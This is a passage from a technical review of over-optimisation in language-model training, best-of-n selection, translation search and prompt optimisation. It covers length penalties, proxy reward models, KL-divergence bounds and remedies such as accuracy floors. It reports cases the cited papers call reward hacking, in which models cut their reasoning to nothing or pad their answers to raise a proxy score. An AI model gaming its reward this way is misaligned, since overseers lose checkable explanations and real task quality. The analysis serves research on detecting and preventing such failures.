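Token penalties can seem to work at first and then fail later in training. Wu and colleagues ran ShorterBetter for 600 steps. Accuracy on MATH500 was stable for about the first 200 steps, but the answers kept getting shorter and accuracy then declined. Eventually the model left its thinking section empty. This is a clear case of over-optimisation, and a developer who tested the model only at step 200 would have missed it.

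Reasoning can also shrink or disappear without a length penalty. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model rewarded only for the correct final label, whose explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), a model learned to predict which of two research ideas would do better. Near step 24,000, its answers suddenly grew and its reward dropped. The answers then shrank to 9 tokens, with no reasoning, and the reward returned to roughly its earlier level.

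Both papers call this reward hacking. Choosing a label on these tasks may not take much written reasoning, so a developer who wants only the label may lose nothing, but a human moderator who has to check the decision loses the explanation.

GRPO's training formula may add to the pressure towards short answers. It usually divides an answer's contribution by its length, so it reinforces each token of a short correct answer more strongly than each token of a long one. The content-moderation paper normalises differently to reduce this bias.

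### Noisy advantages and unbalanced batches

Peng and colleagues compared training with and without a linear penalty on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. DDCA is their own method.

| Training | GSM8K: accuracy (tokens) | AIME 2025: accuracy (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2% (1,683) | 21.9% (12,158) |
| No length penalty | 85.1% (1,921) | 25.0% (11,202) |
| Linear penalty | 76.1% (421) | 23.3% (10,160) |
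| DDCA | 85.0% (1,211) | 26.5% (9,616) |

They give two explanations for the damage. One is that wrong answers distort the comparison of lengths. If n of the G answers in a group are correct, with average length L, the reward of a correct answer minus the group mean is

(1 − n/G) − γ × (ℓ − (n/G) × L).

The formula compares the answer's length ℓ with a fraction of the average correct length. If 2 of 8 answers are correct and both have 1,000 tokens, the comparison length is 250 tokens, so both count as 750 tokens too long even though they are the same length.

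This derivation leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. In the example, the penalty multiplies the rewards for both correct answers by the same factor, which shrinks the standard deviation by that factor too, so the final advantages are the same as without a penalty. The distortion matters for methods that skip this division, or when correct answers differ in length.

The division causes a different problem when every answer in a group is correct. Suppose four correct answers have 100, 100, 100 and 200 tokens. With γ = 0.0001, their rewards are 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.98. GRPO turns these into advantages of about +0.58 for each short answer and −1.73 for the long one. The advantages would be the same if γ were a hundred times smaller. When all the answers are correct, length alone determines the advantages, however small the penalty. Small batches have the same effect in prompt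 search because they can produce tied scores, and any positive penalty then favours the shorter prompt.

The other explanation is that a fixed penalty is too harsh on hard problems and too lenient on easy ones. The results in the table suggest the opposite. The linear penalty shortened answers on GSM8K by 78% and lowered accuracy by 9.0 points. On the much harder AIME problems, it shortened answers by 9% and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points, or about half a question out of 30. Strong pressure to shorten answers to questions that the model nearly always gets right would produce this pattern. The comparison is imperfect because the penalised run used GRPO, while the run without a penalty used a related method that does not divide by the standard deviation.

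Liu and colleagues attribute most of the accuracy lost by earlier methods to the training procedure. A truncation limit makes rewards noisy, because an otherwise correct answer that runs slightly over the limit earns a reward of 0. When they sampled 16 answers to each of 512 questions, the average variance of the advantages rose from 0.29 with a 16,000-token limit to 0.40 with a 4,000-token limit. GRPO estimates the standard deviation from the same 16 rewards it is normalising, which biases the advantages, and Liu and colleagues argue that this bias grows with the noise.

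They replaced this estimate with a standard deviation calculated over the whole batch. With GRPO, accuracy on AIME 2024 kept falling as answers got shorter. With the new estimate, accuracy began to recover after about 100 steps and ended about 3% higher at a similar length.

Early in training, all 16 answers earned nothing on nearly half of the questions, mostly because they ran over the limit. Later, all 16 earned full reward on almost 40% of the questions. When all 16 rewards are equal, every advantage is zero, so the question has no direct influence on the update. Early updates therefore depend mainly on questions that the model can already answer briefly. In a run with this problem, answers settled at around 2,000 tokens although the limit was 4,000, so the model cut reasoning that it could have kept without penalty.

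### Shorter reasoning without the loss

Liu and colleagues' method, DLER, keeps the plain truncation limit but changes other parts of the training. It normalises rewards over the whole batch and replaces questions on which all the answers earn the same reward. It also relaxes a cap on how much one update can raise a token's probability. The old cap had blocked about 1% of tokens, many of them words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" that begin a new line of reasoning.

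With these changes, answers first became much shorter and then grew again to use more of the limit. Across five mathematics benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter model's average answer length fell from 7,747 tokens to 2,405, and its accuracy rose on all five, including from 55.4% to 55.6% on AIME 2024. Answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter model became 77% shorter, and its accuracy also rose on every benchmark.

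The comparison is with the original models, so extra training on maths may account for some of the gains, as it did in Step Pruner's baseline. The method was less successful with Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, a stronger model. Answers became about 54% shorter, but accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 66.4% to 63.5%. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to public training data that was too easy for the model. When they added only the largest quarter of the weight changes, scaled by 0.7, to the original model, accuracy was 66.7% and answers were 46% shorter than the original's.

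They conclude that the optimisation method matters more than the penalty's design. The other penalties they tried each gave a different balance of length and accuracy, but none was clearly better than truncation. All of these penalties used a target of 4,000 tokens, which leaves plenty of room to reason, so the experiments do not show that better training would fix a penalty that is heavy from the first token. In the grid world, a more accurate calculation only makes the agent more certain to take the bad exit.

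DDCA instead changes how answers are compared. It calculates one advantage for accuracy and another for length, and subtracts the second from the first with a fixed weight. The length advantage compares a correct answer only with other correct answers to the same question. DDCA then multiplies it by the share of answers that were correct, so the length penalty is a quarter as strong when one answer in four is correct as when all four are. On GSM8K, DDCA preserved the accuracy that the linear penalty lost, and answers were 37% shorter than without a penalty.

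A version of DLER also adapts to difficulty, lowering the limit to 2,000 tokens for questions the model usually answers correctly and keeping 4,000 for the rest. This cut the average length of the 7-billion-parameter model's answers by another 10%, but accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 55.6% to 53.9%.

### When longer answers earn more

Many rewards favour length. In the grid world, a positive reward per step makes the agent avoid both exits forever. Similarly, a scorer that gives credit for extra text leads a language model to write more.

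*AffectGPT-RL* (2026) gives a simple example from emotion recognition. The reward compared the emotion words in a model's answer with a reference list and ignored synonyms. An extra word could match the reference list, and it was not penalised if it repeated an earlier word, so the model wrote long strings of emotion words. The remedy was to multiply the reward by a factor that shrinks as the model's list grows longer than the reference list.

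Human preferences can introduce the same bias, because people often choose longer answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied methods that train a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, the best known of which is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). They trained models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4 judged the results against summaries written by people. As training moved the models further from their starting point, measured by KL divergence, their win rate rose and then fell.

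Adding a length correction to DPO changed the balance between win rate and KL divergence, but performance still fell with further optimisation, and the correction may even have made the decline worse. When the model had moved only a little from its starting point, the corrected version won less often than ordinary DPO, though it did better once the win rate was adjusted for length. GPT-4 may favour longer summaries too, so the unadjusted comparison could understate the correction's benefit.

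A length correction removes only one of the features that a model can exploit. Rafailov and colleagues found that length alone better predicted the reward implicit in a trained model when the model was small or had moved less from its starting point. The researchers suggest that models with limited capacity rely on simple features such as length. If so, a stronger optimiser may exploit subtler features that a length penalty doesn't correct.

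Later work still uses length penalties to limit verbosity. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025), a model trained without a penalty wrote increasingly long answers while its thinking section stayed about the same length. With a penalty, the thinking and the answers grew together, and the answers were shorter than without it. The penalty controlled length, which is compatible with the 2024 finding that controlling length does not eliminate over-optimisation.

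If a prompt optimiser's judge favours long answers, a moderate length penalty could make the score more accurate. The same penalty could make the score less accurate if the judge does not favour long answers, so a developer needs to know how the score is biased before adding one.

### The empty translation

Machine translation provides a case in which the model's weights never change and the score has no sampling noise. A translation model assigns a probability to each word given the source sentence and the words so far. The score of a whole translation y of source sentence x is the sum of the logarithms:

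log P(y | x) = log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + …

The last term in the sum is for the marker that ends the translation. Every logarithm is negative, so each extra word lowers the score, and the sum penalises length even without an added length penalty.

Translation programs normally use beam search, which builds translations word by word and keeps a fixed number of the best partial ones at each step. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) wrote a search that always finds the highest-scoring translation. Since adding words can only lower the score, the search can abandon a partial translation as soon as its score falls below that of a complete one. They used it to translate 2,169 English sentences into German.

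| Search | BLEU | Length relative to human translation | Missed the highest-scoring translation | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy (best next word) | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam of 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

The highest-scoring translation was empty for more than half of the source sentences, including almost all of those longer than 40 tokens.

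An empty translation can score higher than a good one even when the model gives it very little probability. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 to ending at once, and 0.6 to each token of a good 20-token translation, counting the end marker. The good translation then has a probability of 0.6²⁰, or about 1 in 27,000, which is lower than the empty one's. The model still gives 99.99% of the probability to translations with at least one word, but divides it among a huge number of sentences. At the same probability per token, a good 10-token translation would have a probability of about 1 in 165, far higher than the empty one's, which helps to explain why the problem is worse for long sentences.

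Beam search gave better output because it discarded the empty translation too early. At the first word, the search keeps only the ten most likely options. In the example, ending immediately has a probability of 1 in 10,000, which would almost certainly be too low, so the search would drop the empty translation before the probability of the full sentence had shrunk. A wider beam keeps more low-probability openings. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey, reports that quality on English–German translation peaked at a beam of 10 and then fell as the translations became too short. Stahlberg and Byrne found that even a beam of 100 missed the top-scoring translation for 53.6% of sentences.

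Stahlberg and Byrne ruled out empty translations by requiring the output to be longer than a quarter of the source, but many of the highest-scoring translations were still only 0.3 to 0.5 times the source's length. Dividing the score by the length worked better. On a subset of sentences for which exact search finished in time, it raised exact search's BLEU from 27.2 to 36.4, close to the 37.0 of ordinary beam search with a beam of 10. When they instead fixed the length to that of the human translation, exact search reached 37.9. The score was therefore reasonably good for comparing translations of the right length, but poor for comparing translations of different lengths.

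A larger model in the same paper still scored an empty translation highest for 25.8% of sentences. *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) argues that researchers should evaluate the model separately from the search, because ordinary search hides such flaws.

### What carries over to prompt search

The translation results support the earlier conclusion from CROP that a penalty weight that works with one optimiser may fail with a better one. Stahlberg and Byrne similarly point out that length corrections in translation often work for only one beam size unless retuned.

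Prompt search is better protected than translation against short but useless outputs, because its score usually includes a comparison with known answers. An answer-only prompt therefore loses points for every mistake, and on GSM8K that loss far outweighs CROP's length penalty. The translation score includes no such comparison, so an empty translation keeps its high probability even though it is useless.

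The remedies for noise apply less directly to prompt search. One DLER update uses 512 questions with 16 answers each, or 8,192 answers, while a GEPA update may use three. Both methods can suffer when candidates differ only in length because the questions are easy. But reinforcement learning can compare many answers to the same question and train a model to write briefly on easy questions and at length on hard ones. A prompt has to produce that behaviour with a single set of instructions.

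Reinforcement learning also changes a model in smaller steps than prompt search does. The weights change gradually, so a developer can watch answers shorten over hundreds of steps, test saved versions and stop when accuracy begins to fall. A prompt edit applies to every input at once, and a single edit can remove the reasoning entirely. A developer cannot predict such a change from a length curve, so each prompt has to be tested before the optimiser accepts it. A prompt edit is much easier to undo, however, because restoring the old text completely restores the old instructions.

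## How over-optimisation grows with optimisation pressure

The model trained with ShorterBetter kept its accuracy for about 200 steps and lost it later under the same reward, so the amount of optimisation matters as well as the objective. Researchers have measured this effect most carefully for training a model on a score and for picking the best of several answers.

### Best-of-n and KL divergence

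In best-of-n selection, a model generates n answers to the same question, a scorer grades them, and the program returns the highest-scoring one. Increasing n adds optimisation pressure without changing the model's weights or prompt.

KL divergence measures how far optimisation moves the system from its starting behaviour. If π₀ is the original distribution of answers and π is the new one, the KL divergence is the average of log(π(y) / π₀(y)) over answers y drawn from π. It is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural.

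For best-of-n, a short calculation gives the value. Let u be the share of ordinary answers that score below a given answer. An ordinary answer is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 on this scale, while the best of n has density n × uⁿ⁻¹. The average of log u under that density is −1/n, so

KL = log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This gives 1.4 nats for 10 samples, 3.6 for 100 and 5.9 for 1,000.

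The formula is only an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, although many papers treat it as exact. The calculation assumes that every answer has its own score and a tiny probability. Suppose instead that a model has only two possible answers, each with probability one half. However many samples the program draws, at most it always returns the better answer, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. At n = 10 the true value is 0.685, less than half of what the formula gives. The formula is accurate when n samples are unlikely to include the same answer twice, which is usually true of long free-form answers but not of single-letter answers to multiple-choice questions.

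### The gold-model experiment

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* is the starting point for most later work on this subject. It studies how true quality changes as a system optimises a proxy. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so the study used a reward model of 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold model" gives each answer a single score, which the study treated as the answer's true quality.

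Gao, Schulman and Hilton used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels to serve as proxies. They then optimised a language model from the GPT-3 family against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

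The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gain R in gold score:

- Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly it fades. Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose these formulas to fit the data rather than deriving them from a theory. However, the best-of-n formula, which they chose using results up to n = 1,000, also predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot hold very close to the starting model.

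The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero:

d* = α / 2β, with a gain of α² / 4β.

The maximum score occurs at a distance of α/2β, which a caption in the paper mistakenly gives as the maximum score itself. As an illustration, suppose α = 1 and β = 0.25. The sample counts come from the KL formula.

| Samples (n) | KL divergence | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
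| 147 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

Increasing the number of samples from 6 to 147 adds a quarter of a point, and increasing it further to 22,000 erases that gain. A developer who watched only the proxy score would have no reason to stop at 147.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1). The gain falls to zero at e ≈ 2.7 times that distance, compared with twice the peak distance for best-of-n.

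Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More training labels helped too. Four times as many gave a clear improvement, but training four times on the same labels made no difference. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance.

The size of the language model mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty to the reinforcement learning reward acted like stopping training early. It did not raise the gold score at any given divergence, though Gao, Schulman and Hilton warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

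They attribute most of the decline to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy learned from, and the proxy scores these answers less reliably. The formula for regressional Goodhart implies that normally distributed noise alone would not make the gold score fall. Of the two causes of failure in prompt search, this decline is an example of a wrong objective. Repeating the measurement would not help, because a reward model gives the same answer the same score every time. The objective was wrong partly because the proxy had learned from limited data, which is why more labels reduced the problem.

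Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting model in KL divergence than best-of-n did for the same gain. When Gao, Schulman and Hilton compared the methods at equal proxy scores instead, the curves looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. They conclude that KL divergence should not be used to compare the amount of optimisation across methods. For the same reason, neither formula can be used to calculate how much over-optimisation has occurred from the KL divergence that a new prompt causes.

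The smooth curves are also averages over many questions. For one of them, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the proxy picked "A sponge" from 10 samples (gold score 0.48), an answer about tornadoes from 100 (−0.34), and an answer about potholes from 30,000 (0.55). The gold model scored the pothole answer above the correct one. It is a convenient substitute for human judges, but the experiment cannot detect errors in the gold model's own scores.

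### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao, Schulman and Hilton varied the amount of training data but found no clean formula for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, each possible answer has a true reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all answers is relevant to any given question. If the optimiser has M pairwise comparisons and may move at most K nats from its starting behaviour, the gain in true reward is at most

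σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The two terms are separate limits. A small K keeps the system close to its earlier behaviour. The other limit comes from the data, because M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the question. Even if the optimiser knew those answers perfectly, it could only pick the best one, and the best of N normal draws beats the average by at most σ√(2 log N).

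Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), a larger divergence budget cannot raise this ceiling. The budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling the comparisons justifies only about 0.7 nats more.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, found the n with the highest gold score for each proxy, and fitted several formulas to those peaks. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for growth in proportion to √M and 57.1% for growth in proportion to M.

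This is good evidence that returns to data diminish sharply. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), 500 times as many comparisons would raise it by only 40% over this range. The evidence for the square root is weaker, because plain log M explained 99.0% for the same proxy and did slightly better when the labels were noisy. The square root was more clearly better for the larger proxies.

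Aouad and colleagues enlarged their dataset by adding questions, each with 300 comparisons. The smallest dataset covered 2 questions and the largest 1,000, so some of the improvement may come from the variety of questions rather than the number of comparisons.

The new law describes how high the peak is, but does not replace the falling part of the 2022 curve. The theory's example uses a proxy that is the best possible estimate given the data, so the expected true reward equals the expected proxy reward and extra optimisation does no harm. True reward declines only if the proxy makes systematic mistakes about the answers it ranks highest.

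### When true quality rises, falls or turns

The rise and fall in the 2022 experiment is only one possible pattern. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, analyse best-of-n by sorting all possible answers by proxy score and asking how true quality changes along that ranking. A larger n puts more weight on the top of the ranking. For simple rankings, the results are:

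| True quality from the bottom of the ranking to the top | True quality of the selected answer as n grows |
|---|---|
| Rises throughout | Rises |
| Rises, then falls | Rises, then falls, or falls from the start |
| Falls, then rises | Falls, then rises, or rises from the start |
| Falls throughout | Falls |

The curve is guaranteed to turn at most once only if quality itself turns at most once along the ranking. Khalaf and colleagues state the result for any bounded true reward, which is too general. Suppose the bottom 50% of answers are worthless, the next 40% are good, the next 9.9% are worthless and the top 0.1% are good. The chance of selecting a good answer is then 40% with one sample, 61% with three, 5% with 45 and 99% with 5,000. A developer who stopped testing at 45 samples would conclude that further sampling was useless.

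A proxy can be right about almost all answers, and so do well on an ordinary accuracy test, yet still fail under strong optimisation. Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 answers to a single prompt and reversed the relationship between proxy and true reward for the highest-scoring few per cent. If the reversal affects the top 5%, a random answer falls in that group 5% of the time, but the highest-scoring of 10 random answers does so 40% of the time, and the highest-scoring of 50 does so 92%.

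They also trained small proxies on preferences from a larger reward model, with a quarter of the labels wrong in some runs. True reward often peaked and then fell. When the proxy and the true reward conflicted throughout, it was best to leave the model unchanged. Their method for finding the best n requires measurements of true reward, because proxy scores alone are not enough to determine which row of the table applies.

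### Weights, selection and prompts

Wahi extends the comparison to prompts. Training, selection and prompt optimisation can all exploit the same flaw in a scorer, which raises the question of whether one is inherently riskier than the others.

KL divergence gives a partial answer. Let g be the proxy value of a system minus its true value. If the scorer's errors on individual answers span a range of width M, then

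|g(π) − g(π₀)| ≤ M × √(KL / 2).

A divergence of 0.02 nats can therefore widen the gap by at most 0.1 × M. The best-of-n formula gives a divergence of 2 nats at about 19 samples. At that divergence the limit is M, which doesn't rule out any possible increase in the gap.

The inequality sets only an upper bound, so a system that moves further does not necessarily do worse. Wahi proves this with a small counterexample, then works through a larger one with five possible outputs and two flawed proxies.

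| Output | Starting probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A overrates two rare outputs, d and e. Proxy B is nearly perfect except that it gives a score of 0.90 to the worthless output a, which the system already produces half the time. The starting system has a true reward of 0.309.

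Wahi compares three kinds of optimisation. The first, free reweighting, stands in for training. It can shift probability among the outputs in any way, and λ sets how strongly it follows the proxy. The second is standard best-of-n. The third stands in for prompting and has a single parameter t, between −2 and 2. It multiplies the five outputs' probabilities by exp(−t), 1, exp(t), exp(1.5t) and exp(2t), then rescales them to sum to 1. A positive t moves probability away from output a and towards the outputs further down the table.

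The next table gives the true reward. Wahi reports most of these figures, and the others follow from the same probabilities.

| Method | Proxy A, highest | Proxy A, at the limit | Proxy B, at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free reweighting (up to λ = 20) | 0.666 | 0.398 | 0.095 |
| Best-of-n (up to n = 4,096) | 0.680 | 0.100 | 0.000 |
| Prompt-like dial (t up to 2 either way) | 0.607 | 0.603 | 0.042 |

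With proxy A, the dial looks safe. The true reward almost doubles and ends only slightly below its peak, because the dial's limited range keeps the system from concentrating on output e. With proxy B, the optimiser turns the dial the other way until output a makes up 92% of what the system produces. The true reward falls to 0.042 while the proxy score rises from 0.751 to 0.870.

Increasing optimisation pressure moves the system 1.22 nats under proxy A and 0.44 under proxy B, yet the change under B is the harmful one. By Wahi's inequality, the gap between proxy and true value could widen by at most 0.78 under A and 0.44 under B, but it actually widens by 0.20 and 0.39. A limit on divergence protects against errors far from the starting behaviour, such as proxy A's reward for rare outputs, but does little when the system already makes the mistake that the scorer overrates.

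The results of best-of-n sampling depend just as strongly on the proxy. With eight samples, the true reward is 0.680 under proxy A and 0.003 under proxy B. Under proxy B, true quality rises along most of the ranking and drops only at the top-ranked output. Because that output starts with half the probability, each additional sample makes the result worse.

The example shows what can happen but not how often. Real prompts do not work like a single dial, and the dial's endpoints are arbitrary. Limiting it to 1 instead of 2 would have done less damage under proxy B. Wahi rightly concludes that the method alone does not determine the risk. If a richer method can reproduce everything a poorer one does, its worst case is at least as bad, but a particular search may never find that worst case.

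### Why a small edit can be a large change in behaviour

Prompt optimisers often limit how many words a rewrite may change or how many edits it may make. Like a KL penalty, this discourages large steps, but only the KL penalty limits the change in behaviour.

Suppose a model gives an answer without working 1% of the time under the old prompt and 99% of the time after the optimiser adds "Provide only the final answer." Considering only whether the answer includes working, the KL divergence is

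0.99 × log(0.99 / 0.01) + 0.01 × log(0.01 / 0.99) ≈ 4.5 nats.

This is a lower bound on the full divergence, since the answers may also differ in other ways. Five words have caused as much divergence as the best-of-n formula allows for about 240 samples.

A long edit can also have a small average effect. If the refund rule for group bookings changes behaviour by 4.5 nats on the 2% of questions it covers and not at all on the others, the average divergence is 0.09 nats. Deleting the rule could change the average just as little, even though the answers to those customers change completely. A limit on average KL divergence would therefore detect the ban on working much more easily than the loss of a rare rule.

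Combining methods makes it harder to measure how far answers have moved from those under the original prompt. If a system uses an optimised prompt and then returns the best of n answers, the best-of-n formula limits only the KL divergence from answers under the optimised prompt. Wahi points out that adding the divergence between the original and optimised prompts does not give a reliable limit on the total, because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality.

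### The Proxy Compression Hypothesis

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general explanation for these failures, the Proxy Compression Hypothesis, which has three parts. A score compresses many human aims into one number, so some good and bad outputs receive the same score. Optimisation amplifies the resulting errors by favouring outputs that achieve high scores easily. The system and its evaluator may also adapt to each other and develop shared blind spots.

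The first two parts describe length penalties well, because a token count does not depend on what the text says and a search favours whichever text is easier to shorten. The third part applies only if someone also revises the judge or the metric, which most prompt searches leave fixed.

The hypothesis is more useful as a checklist of places to look for trouble than as an explanation. A single number can rank every relevant output correctly, and then no amount of optimisation does harm, so reward hacking is not an inevitable consequence of optimisation under such compression, as Wang and colleagues claim. The hypothesis also doesn't predict where a curve will turn, or distinguish a wrong objective from a good one measured on too few examples. Its four categories of exploit overlap too. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, the prompt that copied a judge's favourite vocabulary fits two of them,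 because it exploits both a surface feature and a weakness of the evaluator.

### The missing curve for prompt search

The published prompt search studies discussed here do not include a full over-optimisation curve, with proxy and true quality measured at many levels of optimisation pressure. Most report results for only the starting and final prompts.

*BayesPO* (2026) searches over prompts by random sampling, starting from prompts generated by APE, an older method. The search tries to lower a training loss, called energy, measured on six examples.

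| Task | Energy, start → end | Test accuracy, start → end |
|---|---|---|
| Second Letter | 178 → 91 | 10% → 63% |
| Word in Context | 236 → 129 | 8% → 34% |
| Membership | 324 → 147 | 81% → 49% |
| Starting With | 191 → 141 | 33% → 14% |

The proxy improved on all four tasks, but accuracy rose on two and fell on two. On Membership, the final prompt contained an overly specific length constraint that probably suited the six examples. This looks more like overfitting than a flaw in the loss. Two points per task are too few to tell whether accuracy rose before it fell.

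Other evidence is even more limited. In *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026), a search on AIME competition problems raised training accuracy from 60% to 66.7%, while validation accuracy fell from 51.1% to 50.2%. Repeating a validation run on HotpotQA with the same system changed the score by 4.2 points, so a 0.9-point drop means little. The 100-update searches by Melcer and colleagues come closest to a long trajectory, but their training accuracy was about the same at the end as after the first pass, and they did not learn consistently wrong labels either. They therefore cannot show what happens to true quality while a proxy keeps rising.

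A recent reinforcement learning study shows what a partial curve looks like, and one way to misread it. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal questions with a flawed reward and reports three early checkpoints:

| Training step | KL divergence (approximate) | Proxy reward | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.0009 | −0.350 | 50.0% |
| 30 | 0.0020 | −0.342 | 44.0% |
| 45 | 0.0073 | −0.088 | 33.3% |

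The logged distances from the starting model are tiny when accuracy collapses, probably because they are averages per token rather than divergences of whole answers. If they measured whole answers, the square-root inequality would limit the change in accuracy between steps 15 and 45 to about 8 points, but accuracy fell by 17. Chance may also have contributed, since the test set had only 84 questions. Distances from different papers are comparable only if they measure the same thing.

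The early part of a curve may be predictable before any optimisation. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) uses several human ratings of the same outputs to estimate how closely a proxy follows human judgement and how that relationship changes under mild optimisation. Its forecasts had smaller errors than simpler forecasts on held-out summaries, translations and stories. The method only approximates behaviour close to the starting point, so it cannot predict the effect of a prompt edit that removes all the reasoning.

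A direct measurement for prompt search would need the following steps:

1. Fix the scorer, the task model and the penalty weight, and run the search many times from the same starting prompt.
2. Save the current best prompt after 1, 2, 4, 8 and more candidates, well beyond the point at which a developer would normally stop.
3. Record the score that the search used to select each prompt.
4. Measure the same proxy again on a large set of new questions.
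5. Measure true quality on those questions with expert review or independently written tests.
6. For a model that reveals its token probabilities, estimate the KL divergence by sampling answers under the new prompt and averaging the difference in their log-probabilities under the new and old prompts.

The difference between steps 3 and 4 would show how much of the apparent gain came from the winner's curse and overfitting to the search examples. If the proxy kept rising in step 4 while quality fell in step 5, the problem would be the objective itself. Repeating the experiment with several penalty weights and batch sizes would show how each affects the turning point.

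The test set would have to be large. If two prompts are each about 80% accurate and run on separate questions, detecting a two-point difference in accuracy at two standard errors takes about 3,200 questions per prompt. Testing both prompts on the same questions would reduce that number.

The result might not look much like the 2022 curves. One edit can make a working prompt fail completely, so accuracy in a single run could stay level for many rounds and then drop suddenly. Averaging many runs would turn those drops into a smooth decline, so the results should include the individual runs as well as the average.

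## Ways to limit over-optimisation in prompt search

A remedy works only against the cause it addresses. The table matches the main remedies to their causes.

| Problem | Remedy | Evidence from prompt search |
|---|---|---|
| The score values length wrongly | Minimum accuracy | Used to filter results, not to steer a search |
| The score values length wrongly | Pareto front | Compared directly with other searches |
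| Too few examples | More validation questions | Tested, with benefits that depend on the optimiser |
| Too few examples | Same questions for both prompts | In common use, but its benefit was measured in model evaluation |
| Too few examples | Several answers per question | Borrowed from model evaluation |
| Faulty scorer | Mechanical checks | One field report, with no comparison group |
| Faulty scorer | Several judges | Borrowed from model evaluation and reward modelling |
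| Lost instructions | Version comparison and rare-case tests | No controlled test |

### Penalty weights, accuracy floors and Pareto fronts

A weighted penalty is right when the developer knows how much accuracy they would give up to save a token. Otherwise the choice of weight is partly a guess. With Gemini on LogiQA, any weight λ between about 0.015 and 0.117 ranks CROP's concise prompt above both "Think step by step" and the answer-only prompt. On GSM8K the range is about 0.025 to 2.05. A developer can calculate these ranges only after finding the prompts and measuring them.

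An accuracy floor replaces the weight with a limit. The search looks for the shortest answers among prompts that satisfy

accuracy(p) ≥ A_min.

If a developer will accept a loss of at most two percentage points from Gemini's 65.2% score on LogiQA with step-by-step reasoning, the lowest acceptable score is 63.2%.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Answer tokens | Score at λ = 0.2 | Meets the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
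| Step by step | 65.2% | 541 | 0.452 | Yes |
| CROP's prompt | 64.2% | 181 | 0.575 | Yes |
| Answer only | 60.4% | 5 | 0.602 | No |

The weighted score selects the answer-only prompt, but the floor excludes that prompt no matter how many tokens it saves. Two prompts meet the floor, and CROP's is selected because it is shorter.

The accuracy floor has to stay fixed, because if each new prompt may be two points worse than the one before it, ten updates can lower accuracy by 20 points. A fixed floor also limits the damage from deleting rare rules. In the earlier example of fifty rules worth 0.4 points each, a weighted penalty could remove all of them, while a two-point floor would let the search remove only five. But because the floor applies to average accuracy, one of those five could still be the refund rule.

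An accuracy floor also does not remove sampling noise. On a sample of 100 LogiQA questions, the answer-only prompt would pass the 63.2% floor about 26% of the time, and CROP's prompt would fail it about 44% of the time. If a search tested ten short prompts with the same accuracy as the answer-only prompt, each on a separate sample, the chance that at least one passed would be 95%.

A Pareto front lets the developer choose a trade-off between accuracy and token count after the search. A prompt is on the front if no other prompt beats it on one measure and at least matches it on the other. All three prompts in the table are on the front, including the one without reasoning. The developer can see that saving the last 176 tokens lowers accuracy by 3.8 points, and decide whether that is acceptable.

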